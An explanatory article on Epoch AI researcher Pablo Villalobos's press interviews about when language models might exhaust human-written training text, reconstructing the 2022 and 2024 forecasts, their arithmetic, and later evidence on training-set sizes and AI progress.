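# Pablo Villalobos in the press on whether AI will run out of training data

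## The forecast and the record of his interviews

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text that people have written. For about a decade, developers improved them mainly by making them larger and training them on more text, and by 2022 some researchers had begun to ask how long the supply would last. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gave one prominent answer in two studies. *Will we run out of ML data?* by Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues appeared in 2022, and *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues revised it in 2024.

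Pablo Villalobos is the lead author of both. He has degrees in mathematics and computer science from the Complutense University of Madrid, worked as a software engineer, and was one of the seven founding team members Epoch announced at its launch. He has since left Epoch for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which lists him as a research scholar in threat modelling, the study of how AI could cause serious harm.

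### Why demand outruns supply

During training, a model processes text one token at a time and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to better predict the next token. A token is a word or piece of a word, averaging about 0.8 of an English word. To make a model more capable, developers generally increase parameters and tokens together, because a large model trained on too little text performs worse than its size would allow. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that for a given amount of compute, the total number of calculations used in training, the strongest model is trained on roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Researchers call this balance compute-optimal. The ideal amount of text therefore grows with the square root of compute, so a developer with a hundred times the compute would ideally use ten times the text.

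Many developers "overtrain" small models, giving them more text than the 20-to-1 rule prescribes. An overtrained model performs somewhat worse than a larger one trained by the rule with the same compute, but it costs less to run each time somebody puts a question to it. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Meta overtrained the 70-billion-parameter version of its Llama 3 model tenfold. In a feature for Nature (December 2024), Nicola Jones reported Villalobos's estimate that the number of tokens used to train language models had risen a hundredfold since 2020, from hundreds of billions to tens of trillions.

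Text has no comparable source of growth, because people have to write it. According to the full version of the second study, by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, the number of internet users rises by 2 to 4% a year, and there is little sign that each user writes much more than before; tweets per Twitter user, for example, have stayed roughly constant. (The team replaced the first study's preprint with this version, so citations often date it 2022.) Hiring writers would not close the gap either. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year and would cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

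### How the two studies work

Both studies compare the data stock, which is the total amount of text that exists and could be used for training, with the size of the largest training sets. The stock grows slowly, while the training sets grow fast. When the two are equal, a single training run would use all the text there is.

In 2022 the team focused on high-quality text, which had passed some filter for usefulness: books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia and selected web pages. They treated it as a roughly even mix of web pages and curated collections, and estimated the total at about 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion. Their later summary gives this as about 10 trillion tokens. They classed all other text as low-quality, a much larger stock that they forecast would run out later.

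For the second study, Villalobos and colleagues began by estimating the size of the whole web. They used the size of Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion pages, as a proxy for the number of pages that search engines reach. The average page in Common Crawl, a large open archive of web pages, holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Together, these figures give about 440 trillion tokens. The team then ran a simulation to account for the uncertainty in each number, which gave a median of 510 trillion tokens and a 95% range of 130 to 2,100 trillion. Most of that spread comes from the page count, which could be anywhere between 100 billion and 1,200 billion.

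They were also unsure how fast the web grows. Google's index seems to have stayed about the same size for a decade, possibly because old pages disappear about as quickly as people create new ones. The team settled on growth of between 0 and 10% a year. A higher rate would not change the forecast much. At 20% instead of 10%, the stock after ten years would be about two and a half times as large, and training sets grow by nearly that factor in a single year.

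Villalobos and his co-authors checked their estimate based on web pages with a second one based on the number of people writing online. From the user statistics of large platforms, they estimated that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. They scaled that figure to the number of internet users in each year and added up the results, which gave 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web, including closed platforms that search engines mostly cannot reach. In Nature, Jones attributes this figure to Villalobos as the total stock of text on the internet. It is an upper bound, far above the amount anyone could usefully train on.

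The team made two adjustments to get from the indexed web's 510 trillion tokens to a usable figure, each based on a finding that appeared after the first study.

The first concerns quality. Penedo and colleagues showed in 2023 that models trained on carefully filtered and deduplicated web text can outperform those trained on curated collections. That undid the assumption that about half of all high-quality training text had to come from sources such as books and papers. Because the web is much larger than those sources, the estimate of high-quality text rose fivefold. How strictly to filter is still a matter of judgement. In one experiment that the team cites, the best results came from keeping only about a tenth of the original crawl, while Penedo's group kept more. In the paper, the team assumes that between 10 and 40% of deduplicated web text is good enough to use without much loss.

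The second adjustment is for rereading. Developers had usually trained a model on each text only once. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that a model learns about as much from four passes over the same text as from four times as much new text, though the benefit falls off quickly after that. In their results, the greatest possible gain from repeated passes was between 3 and 15 times the original amount. Villalobos and colleagues capped it at five, reasoning that the upper figure would take a very wasteful number of passes and that developers in practice make between one and four. In their summary, they credit the 2023 finding with a further two- to fivefold increase.

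The effective stock is the data stock minus the text too poor to use, plus the gain from training on the rest several times. Villalobos and colleagues put it at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. Two gains, one fivefold and the other between twofold and fivefold, account for most of the increase from the 2022 figure, raising it from ten trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion. This increase came from researchers finding out how to get more from existing text, not from newly written text, so the stock is not a fixed quantity.

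The demand line comes from a database of notable AI models that Epoch maintains. Its origins are older than the institute: Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director and a co-author of both studies, told the podcast AXRP (2024) that he and Villalobos had begun writing down such information together before Epoch existed. About 80 language models from 2010 to 2024 give a growth rate of 2.4 times a year in the size of training sets. That trend cannot go on for ever, because chips, electricity and money set limits on compute, so the team made a second projection from compute alone. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6 × N × D calculations. If training is compute-optimal, D = 20 × N, and substituting for N gives

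D = √(20 × C / 6).

The final demand line gives equal weight to the two projections. On the median estimate, it meets the supply line in 2028, at a training compute of about 5 × 10²⁸ calculations. For that much compute, the formula gives roughly 400 trillion tokens, which is the effective stock after a few more years of growth. The historical trend gives a similar date, since growth of 2.4 times a year from about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 takes a little over four years to reach 400 trillion. The date is earlier if models are overtrained.

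### What Villalobos told journalists

Seven known articles include remarks by Villalobos on the forecast. They vary in reliability as evidence because some give his own words, while others give a reporter's summary or a translation.

The earliest article is Tammy Xu's *We could run out of data to train AI language programs*, which reported the forecast in MIT Technology Review in the month of the first study. Xu paraphrases Villalobos on only one point, that the line between high- and low-quality text can be fuzzy, but people view high-quality text as better written, and professional writers often produce it. The article attributes its suggestions for getting around a shortage to Swabha Swayamdipta and Percy Liang, two academics outside Epoch, and none to Villalobos. His remark about quality has held up well, because Penedo's result later moved the line he described and the forecast changed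 accordingly.

The Wall Street Journal spoke to Villalobos in April 2024, shortly before the second study came out, and the Indian business paper Mint reprinted the piece. In June, Ben Turner quoted him at more length for Live Science, in *AI models could devour all of the internet's written knowledge by 2026*. Turner's direct quotations are useful, but his summary mixes up the two studies. He presents the dates when low-quality text and images would run out as results of the new paper, but Villalobos and colleagues published those dates in 2022.

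Only heise online's *AI training with synthetic data* prints a whole interview in question-and-answer form. It mainly covers synthetic data, which is training data produced by AI models rather than people. The German site translated the interview into English "with technical assistance" and had editors review the result. The translation conveys his argument well but is a poor guide to his exact wording. It is undated, but Villalobos mentions AlphaGeometry, a geometry program that its makers described in 2024, so the interview took place that year or later.

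Jones's feature in Nature is the best source in English for Villalobos's own words, because it quotes him directly several times and distinguishes the quotations from her paraphrases. *The Collapse of GPT*, a shorter news story in Communications of the ACM, quotes him on model collapse, the loss of quality and variety when developers repeatedly train models on the unfiltered output of other models. It is also undated, and refers to a study from July 2024.

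The last of the seven, *GenAI*, is published by the business software company SAP and sets Villalobos's comments beside those of two SAP managers. It calls GPT-4.5 OpenAI's latest model, which places it in 2025. The unnamed writer attributes the 2024 forecast to the 2022 paper, very likely because of the shared preprint, and credits it partly to researchers at Berkeley, although the paper lists no author from there. The quotations may well be accurate, but the framing around them needs checking against the studies.

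| Date | Outlet | Form | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | MIT Technology Review, by Xu | Paraphrase | The line between high- and low-quality text |
| April 2024 | The Wall Street Journal | Paraphrase and short quotation | How much text the next models would need |
| June 2024 | Live Science | Short quotations, one paraphrase | Effects of a shortage; private data |
| Undated, 2024 or later | heise online | Full interview, in translation | "Peak data"; synthetic data; model collapse |
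| December 2024 | Nature | Several quotations, with paraphrase | Mood at AI companies; new sources of data; later progress |
| Undated, after July 2024 | Communications of the ACM | Short quotation, with paraphrase | Whether synthetic data can improve models |
| 2025, month unknown | SAP | Short quotations, with paraphrase | Untapped text; synthetic data for code; new training methods |

Private data, in the table, means text that is not on the open web, such as emails, messages and content that platforms hold.

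When the second study came out, the Associated Press distributed a story by O'Brien (2024), *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data could run out of human-written text*. In it, Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author of the study, compared the hunt for text to a "literal gold rush" that uses up a finite resource. The story does not quote Villalobos. The resource that comes up in his own interviews is oil, in the one with heise. Four days later, The Washington Times (2024) repeated a quotation from Besiroglu and wrongly called him the paper's lead author.

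Fortune (2025) quotes Villalobos, but from his interview with Nature, so the article does not add to the count. None of the seven is in Spanish, although Jones describes him as based in Madrid. When del Castillo (2024) covered the subject for the Spanish news site elDiario.es that April, Sevilla spoke for the institute. He revealed that the main change in the forthcoming study was that the team now believed text it had classed as low-quality, such as YouTube transcripts and social media posts, would be useful for training highly capable models.

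## When the text would run out, and how sure he was

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues projected that high-quality text would run out in less than two years. Training sets would match the stock of high-quality text in mid-2024 if they kept growing as they had in the past, or in early 2024 if their growth followed the expected supply of compute. Both 90% intervals ended before the close of 2025. That means roughly a 50% chance of exhaustion by mid-2024 and a better than 90% chance by 2026. Low-quality text would last much longer, with median dates of 2032 and 2040.

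Those are narrow intervals for a forecast with so many guesses in it, and the team did not fully trust them. In a summary of the paper, Villalobos and colleagues wrote that all their conclusions relied on the "unrealistic assumptions" that trends in using and producing data would continue and that nobody would find major ways to learn more from less data. They called the uncertainty about the model itself very high. They also polled some of Epoch's staff, who on average gave about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040, even though the team had forecast that high-quality text would almost certainly run out by 2026.

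The 2022 forecast was right about the growth of training sets, which passed the estimated 10 trillion tokens on schedule. The *synthetic pretraining tracker*, an online table of models whose parameters anyone can download, lists 12 trillion tokens for Databricks' DBRX, released in March 2024, and 15.6 trillion for Meta's Llama 3.1, released that July. But the forecast underestimated the stock of text, and the team later revised that estimate upwards.

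### From 2024 to 2028, and perhaps later

In April 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that Villalobos and his colleagues planned to move their date to 2028. That month Stanford University's annual AI Index Report included Epoch's earlier projection, and headlines followed about models running out of new text by the end of the year. Quach (2024) asked Sevilla about the projection in *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, for the news site Semafor. Sevilla expected companies to face no real shortage until the end of the decade at the earliest, and thought there would still be enough public text "five or six years from now", in 2029 or 2030. That is a little later than the date his institute was about to publish, though well within its margin of error.

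The second study, published in June, gave a median date of 2028 and an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. A rough calculation shows why the interval is so wide. The largest training sets in 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens, and the team's 95% range for their growth was 1.9 to 3 times a year. Training sets would reach the low estimate of the effective stock, 100 trillion tokens, in about two years at the fastest rate, and the high estimate, 1,000 trillion, in a little over seven years at the slowest.

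Most headlines gave a single year, 2026. Live Science gave it as the date "by" which models could use up the internet's text, and the headline on O'Brien's Associated Press story read "as early as 2026", although the story itself gave the full range. In the 2022 study, 2026 was the year by which high-quality text would almost certainly be gone, but in the 2024 study it was the early end of the range. People who read only the headlines would have missed this change in the forecast.

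Other reports left out the early years instead. The writer for SAP said the start of the window had moved from 2026 to 2028. Rogelberg (2025), in *Elon Musk says AI has already gobbled up all human-produced data*, gave Epoch's range as 2028 to 2032. Both writers probably mistook the median for the lower bound.

Villalobos told heise online that the text would run out in "probably between two and six" years, which means 2026 to 2030 if he was speaking in 2024, or 2027 to 2031 if he was speaking in 2025. He added that other researchers had estimated somewhat longer or shorter periods.

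By 2025 he thought the date could slip again. According to SAP, he pointed to "some relatively small but very high-quality sources" that nobody had tapped, including digitised documents in libraries, but warned that these "might not be enough" to postpone the problem much further. His earlier work supports this warning. In an appendix to the 2022 study, the team estimated that all digitised books came to between 0.6 and 1.8 trillion words, or at most about 2.3 trillion tokens. Even with five passes over the books, that adds less than 4% to an effective stock of 300 trillion tokens, which delays the date by about three weeks if training sets double every year. Books on paper are a larger reserve, since the team guessed in the same appendix that only 2 to 20% of published books are digitised. Landymore (2026), in *AI Companies Are Buying Antique Books, Ingesting Their Contents to Train Models*,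 reported that AI companies were buying up old books, extracting the text and destroying the copies, even very rare ones.

### How overtraining brings the date forward

The median of 2028 assumes compute-optimal training. If a developer overtrains a model by a factor k, the formula for the amount of text becomes

D = √(20 × k × C / 6).

Overtraining a model k-fold takes √k times as much text for the same compute, so fivefold overtraining takes 2.2 times as much and hundredfold takes ten times. Villalobos and colleagues projected that developers would use up the stock of text in 2027 with fivefold overtraining and in 2025 with hundredfold. They gave no date for tenfold overtraining, the level of Llama 3, but the same arithmetic points to 2026.

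The date when the text would run out depends partly on a commercial choice, how much developers overtrain their models. The team's hundredfold figure comes from a simplified model of a developer's revenues and costs, in which overtraining by up to that much could maximise profit, depending on how strongly demand responds to a better AI model. In the paper's conclusion, they allowed for a smaller shift in the date, of one or two years.

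### How much time more text would buy

Villalobos told Nature that even a tenfold increase in the stock "only buys you around three years of scaling". The article does not include his working, so what follows is a reconstruction. If training sets grow by a factor g each year, a stock k times as large lasts longer by

t = log k / log g years.

If compute grows fourfold a year, training sets double every year under the square-root rule for compute-optimal training, and a stock of text ten times the size of the current training set lasts another 3.3 years. If training sets grow by a factor of 2.5 a year, close to the historical trend in the 2024 study, the stock lasts 2.5 years. His estimate of "around three" falls between the two.

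Jones also reports in Nature that Villalobos estimated private data at perhaps another quadrillion tokens (1,000 trillion), enough to delay the bottleneck by a year and a half. Adding that to the 510 trillion tokens of the indexed web almost triples the stock. If training datasets double in size every year, the extra data would last about 1.6 years, which is close to his estimate.

Epoch's researchers have given several growth rates over the years, and the answers depend a good deal on which one is used:

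| Yearly growth of training sets | Basis | Years from a tenfold stock | Years from a quadrillion private tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 times | Compute growing fourfold, square-root rule | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| 2.2 times | Compute growing fivefold, square-root rule | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| 2.4 times | Historical trend in the 2024 study | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 2.7 times | Epoch's 2025 report on AI in 2030 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 3.0 times | Villalobos to heise online; Sevilla to Semafor | 2.1 | 1.0 |
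| 3.7 times | Epoch's web page on dataset trends | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Both of his figures fit the square-root rule, which gives growth of slightly more than double a year, but not the tripling he mentioned to heise. At that rate, a tenfold stock would last barely two years. He was probably thinking of a future in which compute determines the growth rate.

Villalobos and colleagues also give a delay of a year and a half in their 2024 paper, but they calculated it differently. They estimated about a quadrillion tokens each for content platforms and messaging apps, and added an upper estimate of about a quadrillion for the indexed web, for a total of three quadrillion, again a threefold increase. Nature's figure for private data, one quadrillion, is half the paper's two quadrillion. Jones also writes as if the delay already accounts for the poor quality of much private text, but Villalobos and colleagues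 calculated it before making any such adjustment. If half of Nature's quadrillion were useless, the delay would be only about one year.

### People who said the shortage had already come

Shayne Longpre, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, leads the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group that audits training data. He told Nature in late 2024 that he strongly suspected the coming bottleneck was already starting to have an effect. He and his colleagues had studied access to the best and most heavily used web sources in three widely used training sets. The share of that text closed to the programs that collect it rose from less than 3% in 2023 to between 20 and 33% in 2024.

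Blocking is a different problem from the one Villalobos modelled, because blocked text still exists. If it shrank the whole stock by 20 to 33%, and data use doubled every year, the text would run out only four to seven months sooner. But the blocking was concentrated in the sources developers value most, so it could well affect them long before they had used up the rest of the web.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, went much further in January 2025. "The cumulative sum of human knowledge has been exhausted in AI training," he said in an interview reported by Rogelberg, and he said this happened "basically last year". If he meant the amount of text, published figures do not support the claim. The largest training set in the *synthetic pretraining tracker* at that point, for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, had 18 trillion tokens, about 6% of Villalobos's estimate of the effective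 stock. Musk may have known of larger ones, and the tracker lists the training set of xAI's Grok-1 as undisclosed.

Neema Raphael, chief data officer at the bank Goldman Sachs, said on a podcast in 2025 that "we've already run out of data." Murrell (2025), in the blog post *AI and Data Exhaustion*, took the remark from The Independent, along with one from 2024 by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that "we've achieved peak data". Neither man is quoted as giving a figure. Sutskever argued that there is only one internet and it will not yield much more. Villalobos would largely accept this, since he also forecasts that the stock of text will grow slowly.

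Villalobos passed on better evidence of an early shortage. He told SAP about a podcast in which OpenAI researchers said a lack of fresh data had held them back more than a lack of computing power when they developed GPT-4.5. A company can run short of new text worth adding while most of the web remains unused, and in that sense Longpre's suspicion is compatible with a median of 2028.

### Where training sets stand in 2026

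The largest training sets that developers have disclosed are still far below the limit. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, from April 2025, used about 40 trillion tokens, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 models, a month later, used 36 trillion. The figures for 2026 are slightly lower. The *synthetic pretraining tracker*, last updated in February, lists 30.5 trillion for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, including images, and 28.5 trillion for Zhipu AI's GLM-5. DeepSeek reports more than 32 trillion for its V4 models, which the news site ForkLog says were released on 24 April. Each of these is roughly a tenth of the 300 trillion tokens in Villalobos's estimate, and not all of the data is human writing. More than 8 trillion of the 17 trillion tokens used to train Arcee's Trinity Large, for instance, were synthetic.

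The trend in the 2024 study put the largest training sets at about 24 trillion tokens in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026. Llama 4 Scout's training set was above that trend, and DeepSeek V4's is well below it. If growth resumed from V4's 32 trillion tokens at 2 to 2.4 times a year, training sets would reach 300 trillion between late 2028 and mid-2029. The 2025 date for hundredfold overtraining has passed without any disclosed training set coming close.

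Epoch AI's view has changed little. In September 2025 it published *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, which estimated that training sets had recently been growing by a factor of 2.7 a year. Epoch expected existing public text, along with other data such as images, to support at least a few more years of growth. It thought human-written text might run out by 2030, but that data as a whole would not.

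The disclosed figures come almost entirely from models that anyone can download, so they don't show what the leading companies are doing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the size of the training sets for their strongest models. Villalobos told heise online he was sure that AI companies had precise estimates of how much data they could get and when it would stop being enough.

Compute offers an indirect check, because outsiders can estimate it from chips and electricity. In a summary online in July 2026, Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. If xAI had used all of that for compute-optimal training on text, the formula gives about 41 trillion tokens, almost the same as the largest disclosed training set. The true figure could be quite different, since developers now also use compute for other kinds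 of training. In the 2024 study's projection, the text runs out at a hundred times Grok 4's compute. If compute keeps growing about five times a year, Epoch's current estimate, the largest training runs would reach that level just under three years after Grok 4's release, around the middle of 2028.

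## How much a shortage would slow AI down

In June 2024 Villalobos told Live Science that he would expect "a relative stagnation in the field" if AI models used up all the available data and nobody found new ways to learn more from it. Models would still improve, but slowly, as researchers had new ideas about algorithms and people produced new data. In the same article, Turner paraphrases him as thinking a shortage was unlikely to hold models back dramatically, because companies had several ways around it.

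The two statements are consistent, because in one Villalobos describes what would happen if two conditions held, and in the other he says they probably would not both hold. Quoting only the "relative stagnation" presents his worst case as his forecast.

The 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues helps to explain the worst case. They described a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text outside its training set, with the formula

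L = E + A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ

where N and D are again the numbers of parameters and tokens, and the other letters on the right are constants. If D stops growing, a developer can still add parameters, but that shrinks only the middle term. The loss cannot fall below E + B / Dᵝ, however much compute the developer spends. The cost would hurt well before that point: Longpre told Nature that scaling up a model without scaling up its data tends to make for slow and expensive AI. Using data more efficiently would reduce the last term without any new text, so the stagnation depends on there being no such advances.

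Villalobos told Live Science it was "quite likely" that the leading AI companies would have enough data until the end of the decade if they managed to train on private data and it proved about as useful as public web text. This is consistent with his other figures. He later told Nature that private data would add a year and a half, which would move his median date from 2028 to 2029 or 2030.

### The 20% estimate from 2022

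Epoch's researchers expected from the start that there would be ways around a shortage, which helps explain why staff polled in 2022 put the chance of a significant slowdown by 2040 at only about 20%. Villalobos and colleagues reasoned that raw, unlabelled data had never been scarce, so there were probably many easy ways to use less of it that nobody had yet needed to try.

The figure is the geometric mean of the staff's answers, not Villalobos's own number, and a geometric mean leans towards the low answers. If one person had said 5% and another 80%, the geometric mean would be 20%, while the ordinary average would be over 40%. The estimate is also about growth in training compute, not in what models can do. A company that ran out of text could keep increasing its compute by using it for other kinds of training, and that would not count as a slowdown in the poll even if its models improved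 less than before.

### The comparison with peak oil

Speaking to The Wall Street Journal in April 2024, Villalobos compared a possible shortage of training data with peak oil, the fear that world oil production would soon reach a maximum and then fall, hurting the economy. New technology, above all fracking, removed that limit, and he thought something similar could happen in AI. "The biggest uncertainty is what breakthroughs you'll see," he said.

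The comparison is therefore more hopeful than it sounds, though reporters have not always taken it that way. An interviewer from heise online asked whether it was a little exaggerated. Villalobos agreed that it "may sound dramatic" but still said that the internet was reaching peak production. He expected a "transition" once models had learned most of what they could from the internet, after which developers would need new sources of knowledge.

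The analogy works best for the size of the reserves. Better technology can let companies extract more oil without finding a new field. Similarly, the effective stock of text grew between Epoch's two studies because researchers learned to filter the web better and to train on the same text several times.

The comparison with oil works less well for what happens after the peak. Burning oil destroys it, whereas text used for training remains available for the next model and to every other developer. If AI companies ran out of new text, only the growth of their training sets would have to stop. Their existing models would work as well as ever, and they could train better ones on the same text whenever somebody improved the method, so the worst outcome would be a plateau. Even "peak production" is a loose fit, since the 2024 study assumed that the web was either stable or growing by up to 10%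 a year.

### Power, money and chips

"I don't think anyone is panicking at the large AI companies," Villalobos told Nature in December 2024, and then joked that if they were, they weren't emailing him about it. The joke, which Nature left out when it repeated the remark in large type, shows that he was judging the mood from outside. Jones adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly acknowledged the problem and suggested that they had plans to work around it.

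Villalobos told Live Science that if private data lasted companies to the end of the decade, "power consumption, increasing training costs, and hardware availability" might become more pressing than data. He told heise that every tenfold increase in scale becomes a new experiment. Companies had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on language models when the models were practically useless, he said, and a few years later had billions in revenue. Now they were spending billions on the next generation. If it failed to bring in tens of billions, the hype would probably cool considerably, and if it succeeded, the next experiment would cost about 100 billion.

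Chips already look like a serious limit. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year. If both rates continued, the share of the world's AI chips needed for the largest run would double each year, which cannot last long.

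A shortage of chips would also postpone the shortage of text. In Epoch's projection, the text runs out when training runs reach a certain amount of compute. If the compute used in training runs grew only as fast as the supply of new chips, by a factor of 2.5 a year, it would reach that level five years after Grok 4's release instead of just under three. The text would then last until the middle of 2030 instead of 2028.

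Power and money are under strain too. Every five years, a panel of experts assesses AI for Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. Constantin (2026) summarises the latest assessment in *Stanford AI100 report*. The panel writes that investment in data centres and chips has surpassed earlier booms and is straining supplies of energy and fresh water. Constantin adds that in early November US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. The panel also says that AI "is not yet paying its way", so the result of the commercial experiment Villalobos described is still unknown. But the panel is more concerned about data than he is, and names a shortage of new, high-quality data as a limit on scaling alongside the cost of compute.

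### Besiroglu, Sutskever and Papernot

Besiroglu, who worked on both of Epoch's studies, sounded more worried than Villalobos. "There is a serious bottleneck here," he told O'Brien. He argued that developers short of data can no longer scale up their models efficiently, and that scaling has probably been the most important way to make models more capable. His argument is strong because it doesn't require progress to stop. Progress slows if the main source of improvement weakens and nothing equally strong replaces it. Villalobos would agree about the importance of scaling, but he was more confident that something would replace it.

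Sutskever predicted a change in training method, much like the transition Villalobos described to heise. In a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*, he said that pre-training "as we know it will unquestionably end". Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. He reasoned that better hardware, better algorithms and larger clusters of chips keep adding compute, while the supply of data stays the same. He called data "the fossil fuel of AI". According to Low (2024), he also believed that existing data could still take AI further, but that the lack of new data would eventually force developers to train models differently. According to McKay's *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods*, he predicted systems that reason and act more independently.

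Two years later, pre-training has not ended, but it has lost some of its importance. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) discusses internal measurements shared by the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic. As pre-training loss improved across successive generations of their models, the models also got better at reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. But OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later o3 had roughly the same loss and very different capability scores, 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens whatever led to good ones. Sutskever was right that developers would look beyond pre-training, and since he gave no date in the transcript, his forecast may still come true.

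Nicolas Papernot, a computer engineer at the University of Toronto, doubted that the bottleneck mattered so much. "We don't necessarily need to train larger and larger models," he told O'Brien, because developers can build more skilled systems by specialising them for particular tasks. Better algorithms strengthen his case. Nature cites a 2024 study which found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which reduces it to about an eighth after two years. The Stanford panel also expects smaller models and smarter algorithms in the next phase.

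When heise put a similar view to Villalobos, he agreed that most applications would use smaller models, but said that large ones were "currently unbeatable" in overall performance and would still be needed for complex work. The comparison of GPT-4o and o3 partly supports Papernot, because it shows a large gain without better pre-training. But o3 is a general-purpose model, so the comparison does not show that specialised models can replace general ones.

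By 2025 Villalobos had moved some way towards this view. He told SAP that other kinds of innovation would "probably at some point" become the main drivers of progress, but added that "whatever method you're using, it will benefit from more data and more compute." Yaad Oren, SAP's head of research and innovation, was more confident that this change had already begun. The improvement from GPT-4o to o3 suggests that Oren was at least partly right.

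### The pace of progress in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities were getting harder to measure.

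The trend is more certain than the exact time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Real work also looks harder than METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's measure with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their staff use AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those the companies found.

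There are signs that AI is now speeding up its own development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises an assessment of Anthropic in which METR found capabilities advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate (range 1.3 to 3 times), with no clear bottleneck ahead. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a shortage of compute could still slow progress later, which is in line with what Villalobos told Live Science about hardware.

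None of this looks like stagnation, but it does not refute Villalobos, because neither of his conditions has been met. The largest disclosed training sets are still about a tenth the size of the effective stock, and developers have kept finding ways to learn more from the text they have. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using public datasets and methods from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used about one fifty-millionth of Grok 4's compute, so the figures may not hold for the leading models. Better data also does not always make the stock last longer, because strict filtering discards much of the web.

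A proper test of the conditional would require a period when companies had used up the text and stopped finding ways to get more out of it. That may never happen, since a shortage would give them a strong reason to keep looking. The 2026 results are a better test of his other opinion, that companies would find ways around a shortage. So far, the results support it best in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in those two fields, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well.

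The evidence is weaker for work that no program can mark. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's report on METR's November update, describes a test in which METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, though some newer models came out "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Human writing may be harder to replace for this kind of work, and Besiroglu's bottleneck could still prove serious.

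## What could replace the missing text

Villalobos expected companies to find ways around a shortage of public text, and he discussed several with journalists. He had high hopes for AI-generated text and for models that learn from their own reasoning and experience. He thought private data could help if companies managed to use it, and he expected little from scientific data.

### Private data

Messages, emails and posts on closed platforms are the closest substitute for public text, because people wrote them too. Villalobos told Live Science that companies were increasingly trying to train on such data, and cited Meta, which had announced that it would use people's conversations with its chatbots. He thought private data could last the leading companies until the end of the decade if they could get access to it and if it was about as useful as web text.

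The 2024 paper gives reasons to doubt both. Villalobos and colleagues wrote that training on this data would be "a grave violation of the privacy" of people who had never expected it, and would probably face legal challenges. They also thought that social media posts were much poorer training material than web pages. Rival companies each hold part of the data, so no single training run is likely to include all of it. In their online summary, they called large-scale use of the data unlikely. Villalobos's remark to Live Science describes what would follow if it happened anyway.

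Private text is scattered across companies, which limits how much it could help any one of them. A company with a fifth of the quadrillion private tokens that Villalobos estimated could add about 40% to the text available from the indexed web. If training sets double every year, that addition would last about six months, compared with a year and a half for the whole quadrillion. What companies said about their practices in late 2024 is consistent with this uneven access. According to Nature, Meta trained on audio and images from its virtual-reality headsets, OpenAI had partnerships for non-public data, and the video-call company Zoom promised not to use its customers' content.

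### Scientific data

Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher at Stanford University, thinks people who worry about running out of data define it too narrowly. At a Bloomberg conference in May 2024, she pointed to untapped information in health care, the environment and education. Villalobos told Nature it was unclear how available or useful such data would be for language models. He said many types of data seemed to allow some transfer learning, in which training on one kind improves performance on another, but added, "I'm not very hopeful about that approach."

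He was more pessimistic here than in his own paper, where Villalobos and colleagues listed transfer learning among the most promising ways around a shortage. They cited a forecast that genomics alone would produce between 2 and 40 million terabytes a year by 2025. They were less hopeful about images and video. They estimated that those on the web are worth about 1,650 trillion tokens, which would roughly quadruple the raw stock and make it last two more years if training sets double annually.

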